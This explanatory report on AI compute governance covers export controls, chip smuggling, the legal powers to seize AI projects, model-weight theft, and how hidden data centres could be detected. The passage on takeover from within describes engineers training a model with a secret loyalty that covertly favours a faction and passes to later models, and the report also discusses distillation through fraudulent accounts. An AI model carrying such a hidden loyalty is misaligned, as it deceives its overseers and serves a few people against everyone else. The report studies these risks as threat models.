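The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export chips to China if their total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

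The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC can't freely sell China the Nvidia chips it makes in Taiwan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls extend to chip-making machines, notably those the Dutch company ASML builds to print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories have to use older machines, which spoil more chips and need more steps to make the same circuit.

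*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls give officials no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding location features to the chips so that governments can track them. So far, Nvidia and its Chinese customers have adapted to most new rules, sometimes by legal means.

| Date | US rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips that exceed limits on both computing and link speed | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
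| October 2023 | Fast computing alone is enough to require a licence | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips by July, according to the Financial Times |
| January 2026 | BIS considers sales of the faster H200 case by case | China's government kept most of them out |
| November 2026 | Licence needed to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

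### The rules at the end of 2026

Nvidia's H200 chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for selling it to China. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it sold to US customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and they faced a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States.

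China's government turned out to be a bigger obstacle to importing Nvidia's H200 chips than US export controls. Deliveries were negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first chips in August, but most of the chips the United States had licensed for them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

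The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending in late October, enough for only about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier, or it may still own some of the stockpile.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and BIS (2026) issued a rule in mid-November to address this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Colossus 2 has nearly 2,000 times as many.

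The rule can apply to chips already running. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting out that much computing to a Chinese company, its operator needs American permission, even if it bought the chips years ago. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers that train models for Chinese companies. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that reports them.

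The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one.

Licences can also hold back projects in friendly countries. In November 2025 the United States approved enough Nvidia chips for a 100-megawatt data centre in each of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, far fewer than their companies wanted. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, when the United States lifted the licence requirement for the UAE. Just Security warned that lifting it also removed limits on Chinese customers renting chips there. The November rule seems to restore some of those limits, because it applies to data centres worldwide.

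### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* separately estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which might add another 3 percent.

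ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a higher total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which also counts Western cloud computing that Chinese customers use. A colleague estimated 2.8 million from demand instead of supply, but he admitted that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s to China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's compute and roughly matches what xAI had at the time, though the smuggled chips seem to have gone to many buyers.

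The researchers combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, they added up indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each, and the total for both years came to about 700,000.

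The first estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. The researchers assumed between 10 and 80 percent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate changes eightfold across that range.

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the chips in the first count. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have imported about 50,000 more chips than its data centres contain. Both were still allegations when Epoch published the estimate, and it is uncertain how many of the chips reached China.

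Trade records suggest that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's figure of 169,000. But Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

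Prosecutors tend to act only after the chips have been exported. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a case in Los Angeles in August 2025 in which the alleged exports had begun almost three years earlier. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In both cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

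### Do the controls slow China down?

Some Chinese developers have said that chip export controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. In late 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less knowledge of the world than the best closed models because it had received less training. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to blame its hardware, but DeepSeek's explanation is consistent with the gap in compute.

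Chinese factories can't yet fill that gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

Prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, according to CNA. That was around three times the price a year earlier. But the US had relaxed its ban on the H200 by then, so China's import limits probably explain much of the increase.

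The 2025 paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the opposite case, arguing that Chinese companies responded to the controls by stockpiling chips, renting cloud computing and innovating faster at home. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation at the firms affected. But a company can innovate a great deal and still be unable to make enough chips.

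The export controls have helped Huawei find customers. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Now Chinese officials want companies to run models on domestic processors and save their limited H200s for training. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, but its chipmakers would have found it harder to win these customers if Nvidia could still sell its best products freely.

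Both sides can be right, because Huawei can gain customers while China as a whole falls further behind in compute. The evidence up to 2026 suggests that the controls slow Chinese AI projects down, though it is less clear how long this will last. China's government is now responsible for part of the shortage. If the report from Hong Kong is accurate, the H200s waiting there have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to depend less on American suppliers.

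### A war over Taiwan

Export controls can favour one side because officials decide who gets a licence. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt both sides, because TSMC also makes the H200s that China is allowed to buy (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Fighting could also damage the factories, and any that survived would still need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts.

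A Taiwan shock might hurt China's economy more than that of the United States. Epoch AI modelled such a shock by tracing how chips pass from one industry to another, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. That measure is not specific to AI projects. Huawei could keep making AI chips in mainland China, while American developers would lose most of their supply of new chips. But the United States already has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which would need many years to catch up at Huawei's present rate of production.

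Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports could make a blockade of Taiwan more tempting in the long run. The fewer chips China buys from the island, the less it loses if the factories there stop.

New factories had reduced the danger only a little by 2026. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Arizona, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor was building a packaging plant in Arizona that it expected to open in early 2028. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, and a regional war could disrupt shipping from there too. American projects would therefore have some domestic production to build on but would still be short of finished AI chips for years.

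### China's controls on materials

China can put pressure on the same supply chain because it dominates the refining of several metals. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and precision equipment. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of sales for advanced chipmaking.

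The threat worked, at least for a while. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October 2025, China suspended the wider controls, and the United States suspended a rule applying its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In November 2026 China extended its suspension until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser points out that exporters still need licences and cannot sell to the US military.

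China extended that second suspension about a week after the new American rule on remote access, even though its commerce ministry had promised countermeasures (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). China may prefer to keep the threat in reserve during trade talks.

A full cut-off of raw materials would affect AI projects indirectly and slowly. An AI chip is mostly silicon, and factories use only small quantities of rare earths, so stockpiles can last a while. Traders can also reroute materials, as they do chips. After the 2024 ban, American imports of antimony products from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply. The risk is greater for specialised parts with only one or two makers, because a chip factory may have to stop if it can't replace a single component.

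### Refusing permits and power at home

The authorities where a project is located can refuse it land, permits or electricity, and in 2026 Texas moved to withhold both electricity and permits. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to start drawing power. On 21 September Abbott also told the state environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

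The permit pause ended on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended, despite reports that Texas had lifted its freeze on 1,800 projects. The 1,800 are requests in a queue, many of them speculative. They total more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. ERCOT had conditionally placed only 204 projects, totaling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier.

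HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that campaigners noticed some construction permits still going through during the freeze. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

The freeze also did little to stop the largest project. Oracle had finished six of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Kern (2026) observes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the projects still going ahead tend to have their own power and a customer. One is a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. A pause on connections therefore hurts smaller developers more than rich ones that can buy gas turbines.

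Longer pauses are possible. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes new laws. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national ban on building AI data centres until laws on safety, jobs and the environment are in place. The Center for AI Safety notes that their bill would also stop all AI chip exports for now, because no other country meets its conditions. If it passed, American projects would be limited to the data centres they already had, and foreign projects would lose their main chip supplier.

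### How quickly a supply cut takes effect

A project that stops receiving chips can go on using the ones it has. Sales of new AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a project were growing at that rate and its deliveries stopped, it would still have about 80 percent of its planned compute after three months, 40 percent after one year and 16 percent after two. Some chips would also break down, and the project would struggle to replace them.

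Unlike a cutoff of chips or parts, a power cutoff stops chips that are already installed. A 2025 Texas law requires new large electricity users to accept disconnection in a grid emergency. A site like Colossus 2, which generates most of its own power, would keep running without the grid until someone also cut off its gas.

A chip embargo works slowly, which gives the target time to design around it, find smugglers or build its own factories. The United States took four years to extend its controls from exported chips to rented ones. An embargo's slowness matters less if the aim is to limit a rival's growth over a decade than if it is to stop a nearly finished training run.

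## Who could take control of a project, and what would they get?

Seizing a project takes control away from its owners, whereas cutting off its supplies leaves them in charge of what they already have. Someone who seizes a project wants to use it, so its value to them depends on how much of it still works afterwards. The chips stay where they are, but staff can leave, and an owner may be able to delete the weights before losing control. The project's own government, a host country, a thief and a faction inside the project would each end up with a different combination of chips, staff and weights.

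### What American law lets a government take

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that some of the act's powers are much better established than others. Agencies regularly use the power to put the government's orders ahead of other customers', but the powers to force contracts on companies and to control supplies are largely untested. The government used the power to control supplies to ration copper and aluminium during that war but has barely used it since.

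An AI developer's legal position depends largely on what the government demands. If the government wants an existing model without the contract terms that limit its use, both sides have a reasonable case, though Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favours the government. Forcing a company to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the act doesn't clearly let the government demand something a company doesn't make. Courts are sceptical when officials find vast powers in vague laws, and forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech. But refusing an order is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block the order.

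The act was due to expire in September 2026. President Trump used it on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so it still seems to be in force.

None of this lets a president simply take over a company. The act once allowed the government to requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953. Without such a law, a president's powers are limited by the Supreme Court's ruling in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to start during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do so. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and had rejected the idea.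 Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

A president who seized OpenAI by decree would probably lose in court on similar grounds unless a statute authorized the seizure. The Military Selective Service Act lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies, but no court has decided whether a language model counts as such a supply. The main economic emergency law is aimed at property in which foreigners have an interest, so it would be hard to use against an American company.

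Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) mentions a reported valuation of over $900 billion for Anthropic alone. That is about six years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

A court victory might also come too late to undo a seizure. Truman could give the steel mills back, but if a government held a developer's weights for two months and then returned the company, nobody could be sure that the government had deleted every copy.

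### China's position

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to help with intelligence work, a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property for defence, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. The party also has committees inside large companies, and state-backed investors hold small stakes with special rights, such as a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary. This influence may make a formal takeover unnecessary.

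Using these powers can still harm China's own technology industry. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start. The wider crackdown that followed made investors wary of Chinese technology companies for years. China also has to keep its researchers, and has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek staff.

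### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic change the terms on which it supplied Claude to the armed forces. Those terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said that if it refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

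These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused, and the government chose to exclude the company. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove them.

The military already had much of what a seizure would have given it. It was running Claude on systems that Anthropic could neither monitor nor switch off, and only the contract banned the two disputed uses. The Center for AI Safety reported in the spring that government lawyers had argued Anthropic could build in a "kill switch". The lawyers later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access. The Pentagon could probably have broken the contract and kept using its copy of Claude, except for any tasks that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. But it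 could not have got the next model or help from Anthropic's engineers that way.

Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic wasn't a supply chain risk under the law before her, which covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She rejected a claim based on the separation of powers.

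The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct. National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, a supplier could count as a risk merely because it can send out software updates.

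The exclusion was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

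Neither court has decided whether the government could force a developer to supply or retrain a model, because Hegseth never carried out that threat. Excluding Anthropic left the armed forces with less access to Claude, and by August the government was discussing work with the company on its newer Mythos model. The threat may have had more effect on other developers. Rozenshtein points out that a threat only has to be credible to change behaviour, and other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

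If a president won in court, the government could probably get the chips and weights within days. The staff would be harder to keep, because the government can order a company to fulfil a contract but can't stop its researchers from resigning.

### A host country

A government that hosts a foreign-owned campus could send in police and control the buildings within hours. The owner might delete the weights remotely, or might already keep the decryption keys in another country. The owner could also cancel local staff's accounts and stop sending software updates.

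The chips would probably keep working. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and the host could run freely available models on them. Even without spare parts, the campus might keep running for years. Meta blamed faulty chips or their memory for 220 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed per year. At that rate, a site that couldn't replace any would still have three quarters of its chips after three years. The real loss could be smaller, because many faulty chips work again after a restart. Pumps and transformers would also need repairs.

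Russia's airlines show how long a country can manage without official parts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it kept more than 400 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Manufacturers stopped supplying parts, but the airlines kept most of the planes flying by taking parts from others and importing more through third countries.

A seized campus would lose importance faster than its hardware wore out. Suppose a host country took a million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of what Colossus 2 has. If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, those chips would make up about 2 percent of the total at the end of 2026 and about a quarter of 1 percent two years later. The host could offset this decline by getting more chips, but the United States would have an obvious reason to stop selling them.

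A host government that takes control of a company can lose the parts of it located in other countries, as the Netherlands found in 2025. In September the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the company would move know-how and production abroad. China then blocked exports from the Nexperia plant in Guangdong that packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

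Contracts and investment treaties let the owner of a seized campus claim compensation, though they don't physically prevent the seizure. Courts in other countries may enforce the award against the host country's foreign assets, which is a real risk for the UAE because it has large investments abroad. A host might gain more by threatening to close a campus than by running it, since the owner would lose the capacity either way.

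### A thief

Copying weights is the easiest kind of seizure because the thief doesn't have to occupy a site, keep it running or persuade staff to stay. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND Corporation, 2024) defines five security levels, the usual measure of how well a developer can prevent this theft. Each level should probably stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
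|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

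Even the most expensive operation in the table would cost less than 3 percent of what Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 cost to build. RAND recommends making theft harder by keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people use them.

Developers have claimed much less than level 5. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3, which was meant to stop criminal groups but not state attackers or sophisticated insiders. That puts it near RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but this doesn't show that the company meets that level. No leading developer is publicly known to have shown that it could keep its weights from a determined major state.

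Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which slows theft over a network but doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but six months at 1 megabit per second. A thief could cut the six months to about six weeks by compressing each number from sixteen bits to four, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

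Most of the known cases are leaks or thefts of something other than a leading model's weights:

- Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted them online within about a week.
- In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer had leaked it.
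- A hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read discussions of the company's technology, but reportedly didn't reach the systems that held its models.
- A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied files about the company's AI chips and the software for running them to his personal cloud account while he was secretly affiliated with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.
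- In spring 2026 hackers stole training data from Mercor, and Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

As with covert sabotage, a state's successful theft of a leading model might never come to light.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in to steal its weights. In a method called distillation, they ask the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. The copy usually falls short of the original. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

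A thief with the weights would need little hardware to run one copy. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of two of the eight-chip H200 servers that sellers in China were offering for about $900,000 each. Serving millions of customers, or running enough copies to speed up AI research, would take thousands of times as many chips. The thief would also lack the training code, the data and the know-how to build the next model.

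Stolen weights lose their value within months if progress continues. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best freely available models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the stolen one for free about three months later. A model that could do AI research by itself would be worth far more, because the thief could use those months to build a better one. Some dangerous uses also don't become outdated. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a newer one comes out.

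### A takeover from within

People inside a project could get everything at once, including the know-how, if enough of the staff cooperated. Legal authority may not give them control without that cooperation. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. A small group with enough capable AI systems could do without many of those soldiers and officials. Likewise, within an AI project, a threat by staff to resign matters less if AI systems do most of the research.

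The faction might be the project's leaders, who could keep the most capable systems for themselves. It might also be a few engineers who train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but covertly favours particular people. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The faction would lose little in such a takeover, because the staff would keep working for a project they believed was unchanged. The project would also keep producing new weights, so the faction wouldn't be left with outdated ones.

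Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a government-run project, including a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would prepare for an attempted power grab. Forethought doubts that rules like these would hold once a single project became extremely powerful, because it could then ignore them.

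### Is one large project easier to take over?

Merging several projects would probably make theft harder and a takeover from within easier. With separate projects, a thief needs to succeed against only one. If each of five projects had a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would lose them is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Even if a merged project had a 20 percent chance of losing its weights, twice that of any one of the five, theft would be less likely than with five separate projects.

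Forethought expects a merged project to have better security and closer government protection, but also to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought therefore thinks centralising is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them.

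A faction that captured one of five similar projects would control only that one. The other four would have the expertise to examine its models and a commercial reason to expose any secret loyalty in them. If there were only one project, the faction would control all of it, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice a secret loyalty. Forethought also expects a single project to have closer ties to the government, partly because a president can pay attention to only so many companies. Capturing that project would therefore also bring the faction closer to the state's power.

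A single project is a simpler legal target for the home government than several companies, but it is harder to bargain with. Five companies could bring five lawsuits, and Anthropic alone brought two, with opposite results. But Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because, as he told its executives, he had many other vendors to choose from. With only one developer, he would have had to compromise or test in court whether he could compel it.

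## Can a large AI project be seen from outside, or kept secret?

A project's own government can demand information from it, but a rival state usually has to gather information from outside. The rival may want to know whether a site exists, what its computers are doing, and how capable the resulting AI systems are. A very large site is hard to hide. Its activities are much easier to hide, and the abilities of a model that nobody outside the project has used are the easiest.

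### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how a small organisation can locate data centres without spies. Epoch's researchers start with company announcements, news reports and social media posts, which often give only a rough location. For example, they had read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large patch of newly cleared land in satellite images of the county, and the buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

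Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. American companies normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the public permit documents list how many generators there are and how powerful they are.

Epoch's method of estimating a site's power from its cooling units worked well at a Google building in Omaha. Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

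The same model failed at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the error because the figure was so unrealistic, and might have missed a smaller one. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Using several sources helps. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

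Epoch is 90 percent confident that its map covers between 30 and 79 percent of the world's AI compute, and the rest is not necessarily being kept secret.

### How large could a hidden site be?

Most estimates come from research on how to verify an international agreement limiting AI, since a country that signed one would have a reason to hide computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a site fade as it gets smaller.

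| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

They conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. That threshold is based on one study of satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records would not identify these sites, because hundreds of other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

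Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. But the compute used in leading training runs was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run two years later would need around 2.5 million. A site small enough to hide may therefore be too small to compete with sites that aren't hidden. It could still become dangerous, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

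Sales records give a separate upper limit on how many chips a secret project could have. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A secret project would reach that limit only if it held nearly all of those, and the chips smuggled into China seem to have gone to many buyers.

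AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, gives a higher figure. It estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. Colossus 2 has about that much compute now, but the scenario is set several years ahead, when the same amount would be less than 1 percent of the world total. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly by using Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. A rival working alone would not have those records and would find fewer chips.

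A hidden site also needs power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and suggests looking for it on the grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might be able to power a secret site without using the grid. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, the same amount of computing would need about 32 megawatts three years later.

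*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and train a model on them. The site might need 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's full-size test capsule, which spent two years underwater off Orkney, drew 240 kilowatts, so the site would need more than 600 such capsules. Undersea cables could deliver the power and the sea would cool the chips, but technicians couldn't easily reach the network connections that fail during large training runs.

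Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working underwater capsule, except in shallow, calm water. The project would be easier to spot during construction, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and outsiders can track those ships. They consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely than an underwater one.

### How soon would someone find it?

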